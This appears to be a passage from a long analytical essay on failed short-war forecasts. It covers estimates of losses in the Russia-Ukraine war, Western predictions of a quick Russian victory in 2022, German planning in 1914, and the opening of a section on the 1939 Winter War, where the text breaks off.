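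Sources disagree about how much territory changed hands in November. Russia gained less than 20 square kilometres, according to an AFP tally reported by Slovakia's ta3 in *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026). Kostenko (2026), on the Ukrainian site DSnews, reports that Ukraine regained 88. Moscow has claimed much larger gains. In October it said that it had taken more than 1,800 square kilometres since the start of September, which Ukraine denied, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says Russia's claimed territorial advances are 'an illusion'* (2026).

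The estimates of the dead differ because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Number | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediazona and BBC list | Russian dead identified by name | 292,000 | 7 December |
| Leaked Russian death records | Russian military deaths registered | at least 490,000 | end of September |
| Mediazona and Meduza | Russian dead, including the missing and deaths not yet registered | about 700,000 | September |
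| BBC | Ukrainian military dead | 200,000 | February |
| UALosses project | Ukrainian military dead | nearly 100,000, and almost as many missing | July |

The named list in Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026) is a minimum, because the independent Russian outlet and its partners can add only deaths that someone has made public. The higher Russian figures come from files that hackers took from Rosstat, the state statistics agency, and gave to journalists in November. The files contain no names, according to Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026). The outlet's journalists checked them against their own list, the register of inheritance cases, court rulings and published statistics, and concluded that the files were genuine.

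The increase from 490,000 to 700,000 is less certain because it depends on how many missing soldiers are dead and how long their deaths take to register. According to Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026), the two outlets' earlier estimates did not include the missing in this way, so part of the increase comes from a change of method. *Over 242,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* (Basmat, 2026) reports that Zelensky had given about the same number of Russian dead in July, within a total of roughly 1.6 million casualties.

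Ukrainian losses are harder to establish because no comparable leak exists and the government has reason to understate them. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of RFE/RL, compared figures from the BBC and UALosses with Zelensky's claims in July, and both were far higher than his. The BBC's figure is 200,000, and the UALosses count nearly matches it if all the missing on its list are dead. If 200,000 Ukrainian soldiers have been killed, the estimate for Russia implies about seven Russian soldiers killed for every two Ukrainians. The Ukrainian figure is seven months older, so the real ratio is probably lower.

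## Western forecasts of a quick Russian victory

From late 2021, American and British intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine, and the American government published much of what they knew. But American officials also expected Russia to win within weeks, as did many of the experts consulted by newspapers and parliaments. Governments that expected Ukraine to collapse saw less point in sending it weapons.

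### Where the 72 hours came from

The best-known forecast was that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale Russian invasion. Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours* made it public in early February 2022, citing several unnamed sources in Congress. They said General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the highest-ranking American officer, gave lawmakers this estimate in closed-door briefings on 2 and 3 February. He reportedly also told them that the invasion could kill 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers.

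Some accounts attribute the forecast to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, but the original report attributed it to Milley. The DIA probably became associated with the figure in May, when a senator raised it with the agency's director at a public hearing. Milley may have drawn on DIA analysis, but that is a guess.

The forecast became more certain as people repeated it. Milley reportedly said that Kyiv "could" fall in three days, which might have meant anything from a remote possibility to his best estimate. By May, the senator remembered officials saying that it would fall that quickly.

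The CIA reportedly knew part of Russia's plan by mid-January, so American forecasters may have partly repeated Russia's timetable for Kyiv and its assumption that Ukrainians would hardly fight. The forecast of losses also overestimated Russia. Milley's figures, which covered only a short campaign, had nearly four Ukrainian soldiers dying for every Russian, but Russia has since lost far more soldiers than Ukraine.

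Officials revised their views within weeks. On 10 March, the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, testified that Russia had not achieved air superiority and that Ukraine could make very good use of more drones and aircraft (Senate Intelligence Committee, *ATA SSCI Transcript 10 March 2022*, 2022). On 5 April, Milley told Congress that the war could last years, Fox News reported. A year later, Garamone's *Milley Says Ukraine Has Leadership, Morale to Beat Russia* quoted Milley on how easy Putin had expected the invasion to be.

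### King, Berrier and the will to fight

At the hearing on 10 May 2022, Senator Angus King of Maine objected when Berrier said that the intelligence agencies had done a great job. King asked how he could say so after officials had told senators that Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. Berrier replied that the agencies had been focusing on the Russian forces, and King answered that they had overestimated those too. Berrier still gave more weight to having predicted what Russia would do than to having misjudged how Ukraine would fare. King told him that refusing to concede a problem would itself be a problem.

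The two men were arguing about the will to fight, meaning the readiness of soldiers and civilians to keep resisting, as distinct from their numbers and equipment. Berrier testified that no intelligence assessment had said Ukrainians lacked it. In March, however, he had told senators that he had doubted it himself, and had called his doubt a bad assessment. Both statements can be true if the agencies never formally assessed Ukrainian morale, but anyone who forecasts a three-day war has still assumed something about it.

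The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 117-960*, supports that reading. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said the United States probably had more insight into the Russian side than the Ukrainian one, even though Ukraine was the friendly country. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion* suggests this was because American agencies do not generally spy on friends or assign many analysts to them.

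By the time of the hearing, Berrier rated Ukrainian morale highly. He told another senator, Tom Cotton, that Ukraine could raise trained and motivated troops better than Russia, a much larger country, because of Ukrainians' "grit". He also expected a stalemate, with neither side breaking through unless Russia mobilised. Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv four months later, in September, before Russia had mobilised, so his forecast was wrong even though he had judged morale correctly.

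### What Cohen and O'Brien found

Experts outside government had published their forecasts, so others could check them. Cohen and O'Brien did this in their 2024 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They collected 181 pieces published between February 2015 and April 2022, looking for work in major outlets and comment by acknowledged experts. By a count of their appendix, 117 came from research institutes and the rest from newspapers, broadcasters and magazines. They sorted the pieces by what they said about the Russian army, the Ukrainian army and the likely course of a war. They also held three workshops with intelligence analysts, historians and former officials.

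They found a "remarkable degree of consensus" that Russia would win quickly, and oddly precise forecasts of how quickly. CSIS itself had written in November 2021 that Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours" if they invaded. An analyst quoted in the *Financial Times* expected Ukraine's army to last only weeks. *The Economist* wrote that the Russians might drive to Kyiv as easily as the Americans had reached Baghdad in 2003. Analysts discussed at length whether Ukrainians could mount an insurgency after a defeat, but rarely whether Ukraine could avoid defeat.

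Cohen and O'Brien partly blame the mistaken forecasts on the habit of counting equipment. Many analysts start from *The Military Balance*, an annual survey of every country's troops and weapons. But the figures available before the invasion support very different conclusions, depending on which ones an analyst picks.

| What an analyst could count | Russia | Ukraine | Russia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
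| Combat aircraft | 1,857 | 160 | 11.6 to 1 |
| Active-duty personnel in all services | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 to 1 |
| Ground battalions | over 120 | 50–60 | over 2 to 1 |
| Russian troops at the border, against Ukraine's army | 150,000–175,000 | about 150,000 | 1 to 1, or slightly more |
| Russian strike force, against Ukraine's army | at most 100,000 | about 150,000 | none (0.7 to 1) |

The last two rows come closest to showing the forces that would fight each other. Even these would not have been enough to predict the outcome, because an attacker chooses where to concentrate its forces. Russia far outnumbered the Ukrainians on the road from Belarus to Kyiv but still failed there.

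More damagingly, Cohen and O'Brien argue that analysts judged the two countries by different standards, treating corruption as a Ukrainian weakness and hardly mentioning it in Russia, where it was at least as bad. Analysts credited Russian soldiers with experience from Syria, where Russia had used few ground troops, but discounted what Ukrainians had learned in eight years of fighting in the Donbas. Many also doubted that Ukrainians had a strong national identity, a mistake close to Putin's.

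A second explanation is mirror-imaging, the habit of expecting an enemy to fight as one's own side would. Analysts predicted that Russia would open with "shock and awe", the American term for the kind of bombardment that began the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Russia could not coordinate air attacks on that scale, and Ukraine in 2022 was far better prepared than Iraq had been after a decade of sanctions.

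Few people had studied Ukraine. Major think tanks published fewer than five reports that looked at a possible war from the Ukrainian side, all in the weeks or months before it began. Britain had teams training Ukrainian soldiers, but according to Hew Strachan's foreword, the defence ministry filed their reports under defence cooperation and did not pass them to the people assessing the coming war.

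Cohen and O'Brien trace much of the forecasting error to the small size of the profession. Between ten and twenty analysts dominated the public discussion. They cited one another and briefed governments, and few had been soldiers or historians. The Pentagon paid for much of their research and had little interest in hearing that Russia was weak. Cohen and O'Brien do not accuse anyone of dishonesty, but they compare the result to groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a close group that suppresses its own doubts.

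### Renz's defence of the specialists

Cohen and O'Brien had already made the main charge in magazine articles in 2022. Bettina Renz, who studies the Russian military at the University of Nottingham, answered them in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), a year before the CSIS study appeared. She defines specialists as people who know Russia and its language and have a record of research on its armed forces, in most cases from before 2014. She argues that these specialists were more careful than their critics claim, and that politicians, generals and pundits made Russia look invincible.

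In January 2014 the NATO Defense College held a conference titled "Does Russia Matter?" and concluded that Russia mattered much less than before. Two months later Russia took Crimea, and Western opinion swung to the opposite extreme. NATO's top commander, General Philip Breedlove, called the operation "the most amazing information warfare blitzkrieg we have ever seen". The strategist David Kilcullen wrote of Putin's "undeniable genius". Fear of Russia also suited people who wanted more money for Western armies, which they thought the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had left unready for a conventional war.

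Specialists objected at the time. Dmitry Gorenburg, an American expert, pointed out in 2014 that Crimea showed nothing about how Russian land, sea and air forces would work together against a capable enemy. In 2016 the Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll warned that overestimating Russia had become the greater danger. Others reported desertions and supply problems in the Donbas. In *Assessing Russia's Reorganized and Rearmed Military* (2017), Giles noted that Western assessments differed widely and gave a confusing picture, and he judged Russia's forces "neither invincible nor still broken and incapable".

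Renz also defends the specialists against the charge that they considered only military hardware. They had written about corruption, conscripts' morale and poor leadership since the 1990s but could not measure these problems. Reliable data are scarce in an authoritarian state, Western researchers can no longer do fieldwork in Russia, and scholars who guess at a nation's morale easily fall back on stereotypes. The effect of such weaknesses also depends on the task. Poor morale and leadership did not stop Russia in Crimea or Syria. Scholars had likewise documented most of the Soviet Union's defects by the 1980s but still could not predict its collapse.

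Renz's last argument is that an army's performance is hard to predict because it depends on the enemy and on the strategy its leaders choose. Nobody outside Moscow knew Putin's strategy for certain. The Institute for the Study of War thought until January 2022 that a full invasion was unlikely, because it would be too damaging for Russia. Renz regards this as a mistake about Putin's judgement, not about the army. She accepts that the West knew too little about Ukraine but does not blame Russia specialists for this. Few Western universities ever taught Ukrainian, and most scholars of international relations paid attention only to great powers.

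### What 181 sources can and cannot show

Cohen and O'Brien did not draw a sample, and they give no rule by which another researcher could collect the same 181 pieces. They do not say how many of the pieces predicted a Russian victory within weeks. Two London institutes, RUSI and Chatham House, supplied 48 of the 117 think-tank items. The consensus also depends partly on who counts as a core expert. Cohen and O'Brien mostly place the people who disagreed, such as retired officers who had trained Ukrainian soldiers, outside the "core expert community", which makes the core look more unanimous.

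The collection's few dozen quotations are enough to show that prominent people and institutions made confident forecasts that turned out badly wrong, but they are weak evidence of what specialists as a group believed. Renz's article has the same limitation, since she also chose her quotations and says her reading was not exhaustive.

Michaels (2024), in *Caught off guard?*, used a more careful method. She assessed what selected experts in Germany published on Russia and Ukraine between 1 November 2021 and 23 February 2022, using criteria set in advance. She found a steady flow of timely and accurate warnings, which German policymakers were not very willing to hear. She examined whether experts foresaw the invasion, not what they expected to happen after it began. Nobody appears to have studied those expectations using a fixed list of experts and a fixed period.

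Much of the dispute fades if one separates forecasts of whether Russia would defeat Ukraine's army from forecasts of whether victory would bring it lasting gains. Cohen and O'Brien quote a *War on the Rocks* article from January 2022 for its claim that Russia could do "almost anything" militarily in Ukraine, but the sentence continues with the question of what kind of operation could bring lasting political gains. Renz quotes Michael Kofman, a leading American specialist, as saying that most scenarios looked politically counterproductive. Many specialists seem to have expected a military victory without lasting political gains, and they were right about the gains but wrong about the army. Renz goes too far when she says that none of the specialists she reviewed confidently predicted victory within days or weeks and treats this as clearing the profession. A paper in the CSIS collection reported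 that most assessments predicted that Russia would envelop Kyiv within days of an all-out assault.

Renz's argument that wars resist prediction also supports her opponents' case. If nobody could have known the outcome, the people who predicted that Ukraine would last only hours or weeks should not have sounded so sure, whatever their training. In his foreword to the CSIS study, Strachan concedes one of Renz's main points, that academic specialists' more nuanced findings had little influence.

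Later reviews of the study split roughly along the same lines as opinion on aid to Ukraine. The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* praised it and called the pessimism about Ukraine deep and unwarranted. In The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), the political scientist Peter Rutland reported the suspicion that Cohen and O'Brien wanted to discredit opponents of full support for Kyiv. He accepted much of their diagnosis but added that Russia still held 18% of Ukraine, and that if the war ended then, future historians might call it a Russian victory. That is a fair point about the war as a whole, but the disputed forecasts were about its first weeks.

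Rutland also noticed that experts had not become less confident. In January 2023 *Foreign Affairs* asked 73 of them whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory. They disagreed widely, but 44 rated their confidence at seven out of ten or higher. A column in World Politics Review points out that misjudging armies is common and not unique to Russia. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, some professional analysts expected more than 10,000 American deaths, but Iraqi forces killed 96 Americans in action, by Cohen and O'Brien's figures.

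### Assuming a competent enemy

In *Strange Debacle* (2022), Christopher Dougherty, a former Pentagon strategist, gives a reason for such errors other than groupthink. He explains that analysts who design war games assume a competent enemy who follows his own doctrine. Planners look for lasting strengths because leadership and morale change from year to year, while a new aircraft takes decades to develop and serves for decades more. They also prefer to overrate an enemy, which wastes money, than to underrate him and risk losing a war.

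Russia then ignored its doctrine and sent small units forward without support. Dougherty thinks Russia might still have failed with a sensible plan for limited gains, but would not have looked ridiculous. Cohen and O'Brien reject this kind of excuse, arguing that the supply failures and exposed columns would have occurred under any plan. The evidence from Mariupol fits Dougherty's view better, because the same army expected a hard fight there and soon adapted.

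His defence doesn't work for decisions about helping another country, because overrating the enemy is then no longer cautious. NATO planners who overrate Russia will buy too many tanks for their own defence, but officials deciding whether to arm Ukraine may conclude that help is useless. American analysts had mostly studied a Russian attack on the Baltic states, where overrating Russia made sense as a precaution, and they applied the results to Ukraine.

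Overrating an enemy can also encourage him. *A Potemkin Military?*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, describes how Cold War planners put Soviet claims into their models. If the Soviets said a motorised rifle regiment could advance 20 kilometres in a day, NATO used that figure. Moscow could then take NATO's fear as confirmation that the Soviet army was good. It is plausible that Western praise had a similar effect on Putin, who already had advisers telling him what he wanted to hear, but there is no direct evidence of this.

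### Weapons that would come too late

Cohen and O'Brien argue that Ukraine received fewer weapons because of the forecasts. In January 2022 a much-discussed article in *Foreign Policy*, "The West's Weapons Won't Make Any Difference to Ukraine", claimed that the balance of forces was so lopsided that any help in the coming weeks would be "largely irrelevant". It argued that only air-defence missiles and combat aircraft might change Moscow's mind, and that nobody could deliver them and train Ukrainians to use them in time. Shortly before the invasion, an analyst told a British House of Commons committee that Ukraine would lose a conventional fight even with very capable weapons, and that the West should equip it for irregular warfare instead. Some officials also feared that Russia would capture whatever the West sent.

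Whether it made sense to arm Ukraine depended on how likely its collapse seemed. Suppose weapons are worth 4 units to the West if Ukraine holds out long enough to use them, and the West loses 1 unit if Ukraine collapses and Russia captures them. If p is the chance that Ukraine holds out, sending them is worth 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 20%. An official who gives Ukraine a 5% chance should therefore keep the weapons at home, while one who gives it 30% should send them, even though he also thinks Ukraine will probably collapse. Officials could have justified sending arms without an accurate forecast, as long as they were less certain of collapse. The threshold would be lower if the weapons made Ukraine more likely to hold out.

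Other reasons for holding back were unrelated to the forecast. According to the Georgian fact-checking site Myth Detector, Biden administration officials told lawmakers at Milley's briefings that large arms deliveries might give Russia a pretext to invade. Some think tanks opposed American involvement on principle. After the invasion, fear of a wider war became more important, and that fear grows as Ukraine does better. Haines told the Senate in May that Putin might consider using nuclear weapons if he thought he was losing and that NATO was about to intervene.

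A gloomy forecast also did not always lead people to the same policy. Several lawmakers who heard that Kyiv might fall in three days complained that the administration had been too slow to send air-defence and missile systems. King suggested that a better estimate would have brought more weapons sooner, but Renz thinks this is difficult to verify with hindsight.

The forecast probably did most harm by supporting the arguments that weapons for Ukraine would arrive too late, that Ukrainians could not learn to use them, and that Russia would capture them. Western anti-tank missiles disproved the first argument within days of the invasion by helping to stop Russian columns. The claim about training lasted longer. Haines said in May that it was very hard to tell how much more aid Ukraine could absorb. Cohen and O'Brien believe that such doubts, left over from before the war, slowed the delivery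 of advanced weapons for years. The armoured vehicles for Ukraine's 2023 offensive came too late for proper training, but by then fear of escalation may have caused as much of the delay as doubts about Ukrainian soldiers did.

### Measuring the will to fight since 2022

American agencies have said little publicly about what they have changed. A month into the war, General Tod Wolters, who headed the US European Command, said that there "could be" an intelligence gap and expected a comprehensive review. Renz cites press reports from 2022 that the government had begun revising how it studies foreign armies. Forbes' *It's Challenging But We Need To Know* shows King, evidently not satisfied, still asking at a later hearing how the United States judges its allies' will to fight.

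Researchers have proposed more ways to improve such forecasts than they have tested. Cohen and O'Brien want governments to consult soldiers who have worked with the army in question, because some of the people most optimistic about Ukraine had trained its troops. But according to The Cipher Brief, American generals who had trained the Iraqi and Afghan armies also praised them to Congress, and both armies collapsed. Kabul fell in August 2021, six months before the invasion of Ukraine. If trainers praise every army they train, their praise doesn't help predict which ones will fight well. Their reports are useful only if someone compares what they said about different armies with how those armies later fought.

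Opinion surveys are another possible source for forecasts. In the FSB's February 2022 survey, Ukrainians' confidence in their army was a better guide than most expert opinion. But many respondents also said they would not defend the country, so anyone using such a survey has to decide beforehand which answer to believe.

Under Dougherty's proposals, analysts would not need to give a single figure. He wants them to state their assumptions openly, test a wider range of scenarios, and study enemy leaders and armies together. They could then treat the will to fight as a variable, and run the same invasion once with Ukrainians who give up and once with Ukrainians who resist. Milley could have told Congress that Kyiv might fall in three days if few people fought and might hold for months if many did, and that nobody knew which was more likely. Dougherty admits that this is hard to say to leaders,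 who press for clear answers, and analysts can feel they have failed when they answer "it depends."

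## Germany in 1914

Germany, like Russia in 2022, went to war with a timetable. In August 1914 its army planned to defeat France about forty days after mobilising and then turn against Russia. The phrase "short-war illusion" comes from this case, though historians still disagree about who in Berlin expected a short war.

### The plan to beat France first

For decades German generals expected a war against France and Russia at once. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff from 1891 to 1905, proposed to beat them one after the other, and in December 1905 he set out the method in a memorandum for his successor. Most of the German army would go through Belgium and the Netherlands to avoid the belt of French fortresses facing Germany, then destroy the French army south-west of Paris. Oliver Stein, in 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, writes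 that Germany chose to start with France because of geography, since France was the only one of the two it seemed able to beat quickly.

The plan left few troops in the east, so Germany had to defeat France before the Russian army was ready. That seemed realistic in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. From about 1910, however, German intelligence saw that Russia could mobilise faster. The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be so strong that Germany would have little chance of winning.

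Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, kept the outline of the plan but left the Netherlands neutral. This squeezed his right wing into a narrow corridor near Aachen and meant he would have to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège by surprise in the first days of a war. According to the Open University's *What was the Schlieffen Plan*, the General Staff had dropped all its alternative plans by the autumn of 1913. Germany would then have to begin any European war by invading its neutral neighbours in the west.

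On 1 August 1914, a telegram from London wrongly suggested that Britain would keep France out of the war, and Kaiser Wilhelm II told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that deploying a million men took a year's work and nobody could improvise it. He warned that the Kaiser would get a disorderly crowd without food. He offered to move troops east once they had finished assembling in the west. A second telegram that night cleared up the mistake.

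The General Staff had planned the attack on France day by day but never worked out the campaign against Russia that was to follow. On 9 September, the thirty-ninth day of mobilisation, the German armies began to retreat from the river Marne, east of Paris. Stein blames the failure on poor communication, too few divisions and exhausted troops.

### The older view

L. L. Farrar's *The Short-War Illusion* (1973) follows German policy from August to December 1914. It describes a government that assumed it would win quickly, tested that assumption until October, and gave it up in November and December. Historians came to accept this account in the 1970s and 1980s and applied it to Europe's leaders in general.

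There is plenty of evidence that people expected a short war. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, spoke of a "brief storm". In 1912 a French deputy, Émile Driant, wrote that the first great battle would decide the whole war. Some French and Russian planners thought Britain could end a war within four months by cutting off Germany's overseas trade. Stein reports that many in Schlieffen's circle and in the Prussian War Ministry, which controlled the army's size and supplies, thought a war between armies of millions had to be short. The ministry argued that modern economies were so fragile that whoever lost the opening battles would give up.

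The popular slogan "over by Christmas" is weaker evidence. According to the historian David Morgan-Owen, in 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* (2025), it emerged in Britain as a reproach to men who had not yet enlisted. People who used it that way were not necessarily predicting a short war.

### Officers who expected a long war

In the 1990s the German historian Stig Förster argued that the General Staff had never believed the war would be short. His essay *Dreams and Nightmares* (1999) asks why generals who thought themselves the best professionals in the world failed to prevent a long war. He concluded that the younger Moltke and his colleagues went ahead even though they knew the war would probably be long and that Germany would probably not win if it was.

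The warnings began in 1890, when the elder Moltke said that the next war might last seven years or even thirty, because a modern state had too many resources to accept defeat after one lost battle. Two prominent military writers, Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume, also expected a long war.

In a letter to his wife, the younger Moltke described making a similar prediction to the Kaiser in January 1905, a year before he took over from Schlieffen. He told Wilhelm that a war with France would be "a long, arduous struggle" against a whole people, which no single battle would decide and which would exhaust Germany even if it won. He also complained about the army's war games, in which the Kaiser's side regularly captured at least half a million men within a few days. Schlieffen had told Moltke that the Kaiser had to win whenever he played. Wilhelm said he had had no idea that the games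 were unfair, so he could learn the truth when an officer was willing to tell him.

Moltke's later actions fit the prediction. He tried to build up long-term stocks, but the War Ministry blocked him. The historian Annika Mombauer argues that he kept German troops out of the Netherlands partly to preserve a "wind pipe" through which Germany could import supplies during a long war. On 28 July 1914 he wrote that the coming war would "destroy the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades".

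Yet he had wanted war for some time. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, he said, "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better" (*The War Council (December 1912)*, German History in Documents and Images). In the memorandum of July 1914, he warned that Germany's military position was getting worse every day while its neighbours prepared.

Förster explains the contradiction partly by the officers' interest in keeping "their elevated position in German society", which depended on their claim that they could win wars. Admitting that Germany could no longer win a war between great powers would have meant admitting that it needed them less. The historian Holger Herwig reached similar conclusions and wrote that they implied a "much darker side to Berlin's decision for war". If they are right, the generals knowingly took a terrible risk, rather than making a terrible mistake as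 the older account holds.

### How far the documents reach

Moltke's 1905 letter is his own account of how frank he had been. His widow published it in 1922 to defend him against people who blamed him for the defeat on the Marne, so she had good reason to choose papers that showed his foresight. But he wrote it nine years before the war, when he had no defeat to excuse.

Moltke's decision about the Netherlands is better evidence of what he expected than his words are, because it made the attack on Belgium harder. But in November 1914 he gave a different reason for it, that he had not wanted to drive the Dutch to the enemy's side, and he may well have had both reasons. The attempts to build up stocks are harder to interpret, because a general who wants more men and supplies has an interest in predicting a hard war, and from late 1912 Moltke was pressing for a much larger army.

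The July memorandum is weaker evidence than it seems for expectations of a long war, because a short war between millions of men with modern artillery could also have ruined Europe. Stein notes that people on all sides of the argument about length expected terrible destruction.

The documents mostly concern one man, Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, who feared a long war. The War Ministry held the opposite view and had the power to act on it, and the officials in charge of supplies did not prepare for a long war. The chancellor hoped for a short one. Germany therefore had no single expectation of how long the war would last. Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* describes an army whose staff, ministry and military cabinet competed for the Kaiser's favour, with nobody except the Kaiser to settle their disputes.

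Allan Mitchell raised another objection in a 1998 review of *Lange und kurze Wege in den Ersten Weltkrieg*, a collection that includes an essay by Förster. If Moltke thought a quick victory was unlikely, Mitchell asked, why did he modify the plan instead of scrapping it, and why did he urge Germany to strike first? Mitchell found no satisfactory answer in the essay and thought Förster's disclaimers about the need for further research weakened it. He doubted that new evidence would bring much more certainty.

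Moltke's character may be part of the answer. Mombauer rejects his reputation as a reluctant commander and calls him "bellicose and ambitious". A man can be gloomy about a war and still want it, particularly if he thinks he would otherwise have to fight a worse one later. The rest of the answer is what he and his colleagues believed about attack.

### The cult of the offensive

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who found false optimism before every major war since 1740, gave these beliefs their best-known name, the "cult of the offensive". In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), he argued that European armies glorified attack just when machine guns, barbed wire and railways were making defence stronger. He called this faith in attack a cult because its followers defended it with bad arguments and appeals to willpower.

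Ferdinand Foch, later the commander of the Allied armies, made a flawed mathematical argument that better guns help the attacker. If two thousand men attack one thousand and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire a thousand more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to ten thousand. But the ratio is still two to one, and the attackers have to cross open ground while the defenders are under cover. If the attackers need four minutes to reach a trench, the defenders can fire two bullets at each of them at the old rate and twenty at the new one.

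British and French officers also claimed that high morale could overcome firepower, and that attacking raised morale. The German General Staff had considered a defensive war several times and always rejected it, because it would give up the chance to fight on enemy soil. Mombauer reports that a naval officer who worked with the staff thought Schlieffen's insistence on attacking even from a position of weakness had damaged the staff's judgement.

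Jack Snyder, another American political scientist, explained in 1984 why armies tend towards such doctrines. An attacker chooses the time and place of battle, so he can plan in detail and force the enemy to react. A defender has to prepare for whatever the enemy may do, which is much harder. Attacking also offers the prospect of decisive victories, which bring an army prestige, larger budgets and freedom from civilian interference. Snyder thought that most armies have this bias, and that it grew in Germany because civilians did little to check the General Staff. The chancellor approved the war plan but left its content to the soldiers.

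The belief that attack is stronger than defence makes a short war seem both possible and necessary. An army that can break through anywhere can conquer a country in weeks, and a state that waits risks being conquered just as quickly. Van Evera argued that states then gain more by mobilising or striking first, and that small changes in the balance of forces seem to matter a great deal. A rival's growth becomes a reason to fight before it is complete, as Russia's was for Moltke.

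The cult of the offensive therefore distorted both parts of Fearon's comparison. It made leaders overestimate the advantage of striking first and, by making them expect a short war, underestimate both sides' combined losses from fighting.

### Objections to the cult

Leaders who believed in attack did not necessarily expect a short war. Foch himself wrote that modern nations would put all their resources into the struggle. According to Morgan-Owen, the French commander Joseph Joffre attacked in 1914 to tie down German troops while Russia advanced, and did not expect his first battles to decide the war. British plans also assumed a longer war. In August 1914 the Admiralty ordered ships that could not enter service until the middle of 1915, and the government began to raise armies that would take at least as long to train. Morgan-Owen concludes that no consensus about a short war existed among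 the leaders of any country. This is convincing for Britain but fits Germany less well, because the War Ministry's forecast was the one that determined how much ammunition and food the country stored.

The generals also had more sensible reasons for attacking than Van Evera allows. Scott Sagan argued in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that alliances required offensive plans. If Russia had stayed behind its own borders, Germany could have beaten France undisturbed, and France could hardly count on Russian help if the French would not attack Germany to relieve Russia.

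The German army paid attention to new weapons, studied the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 closely, and added heavy artillery to deal with strong defences. Its officers had good information about that war but interpreted it to suit their plan. The Japanese had won by attacking, though they lost an enormous number of men, and German officers took this as proof that attack still worked.

Terence Zuber, a former American officer, went further and claimed there never was a Schlieffen Plan. In his view, Schlieffen's planning was flexible and basically defensive. Most historians disagreed, and the argument led researchers to sources nobody had used before. Gerhard Gross describes some of them in "There Was a Schlieffen Plan", a chapter in a 2014 collection edited by Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross. Moltke changed the plan a good deal, and some scholars now prefer to call it the Moltke Plan. The name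 matters little here, because Germany attacked France first in 1914 and tried to win within weeks.

### Believing in a short war and needing one

Förster's evidence shows that German leaders had two different reasons for planning a short war. The War Ministry believed the war would be short. Moltke thought it would probably be long, but he planned for a short one because he thought Germany could not win a long war against richer and more populous enemies.

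Planning in this way can be reasonable. Suppose German planners thought an all-out attack had a 30% chance of beating France quickly, and that if it failed, Germany would still have a 10% chance of winning the long war. The attack then gives them a 37% chance of victory. If planning for a long war from the start would give them only 20%, they should choose the attack, even though they think a long war is more than twice as likely as a short one.

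This only shows how to fight a war that is certain to come, and does not justify starting one with a 37% chance of victory. Suppose that victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and continued peace 0.6, and that Russia's growth would cut Germany's chance of winning a later war to 20%. Attacking at once is then better than waiting only if the planners put the chance of war coming anyway above about 58%. Moltke's claim that war was inevitable therefore mattered more to the decision than any forecast of its length, and he had much less evidence for it. His July 1914 memorandum treats war as almost certain unless a miracle happens, while urging steps that made it more likely.

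Believing that a war will be short and needing it to be short are hard to tell apart from outside, because both lead a government to put everything into the first attack. The need can also turn into the belief. Snyder observed that planners tend to see what is necessary as possible, and an officer who has spent years perfecting the only plan that could save his country will struggle to keep thinking that it will probably fail. The best sign that someone needs a short war without expecting one is that he prepares for a long one even when this weakens the main plan, as Moltke did when he decided not to invade the Netherlands.

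The Russian planners of 2022 also needed a short war, because their army could not sustain a major one at peacetime strength. Unlike the Germans, however, Russia's decision-makers seem to have believed the war would be short. Retired officers had warned publicly that the campaign would be hard, but the decision-makers sent troops in with a few days' supplies and no fallback plan.

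## The Soviet attack on Finland in 1939

The closest Russian precedent for the 2022 plan is the Winter War, the Soviet attack on Finland that began on 30 November 1939. Stalin expected to win in a few weeks and had a Finnish government ready to install, but after 105 days he settled for part of Finland's territory.

In August 1939 the Nazi-Soviet pact secretly placed Finland in the Soviet sphere of influence. By 10 October Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had signed treaties allowing Soviet bases. Stalin then asked Finland for islands, a naval base at Hanko, and land on the Karelian Isthmus, where the border ran 32 kilometres from Leningrad. In return he offered about twice as much land further north. The Finnish government refused, partly because it feared further demands and partly because it thought Stalin was bluffing. On 26 November Moscow accused Finnish artillery of shelling the border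 village of Mainila. Finnish and Russian historians later concluded that Soviet security troops had fired the shells.

### How long the campaign was to take

A month before the invasion, Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told the Soviet ambassador in Sweden that the army would take Helsinki in three days, according to the Russian opinion column *In Three Days* (Kolesnikov, 2024). General Kirill Meretskov, who commanded the Leningrad Military District, publicly predicted two weeks at most. By other accounts, Stalin wanted the Finns to surrender by his sixtieth birthday on 21 December. In Soviet records translated in *Winter War Tank Discussion, Part 1* (Tank Archives, 2015), a corps commissar named Semenov recalled that in war games the army reached Vyborg, Finland's second city, very quickly, "with a break for lunch".

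Some of this may have been boasting. A better guide is the timetable that Dukhanov, Furt and Yermolayev (1939), the Ninth Army's commander and two of his officers, sent to Meretskov's headquarters five days before the attack. Their army was to cut Finland in two by advancing across its middle to the Gulf of Bothnia.

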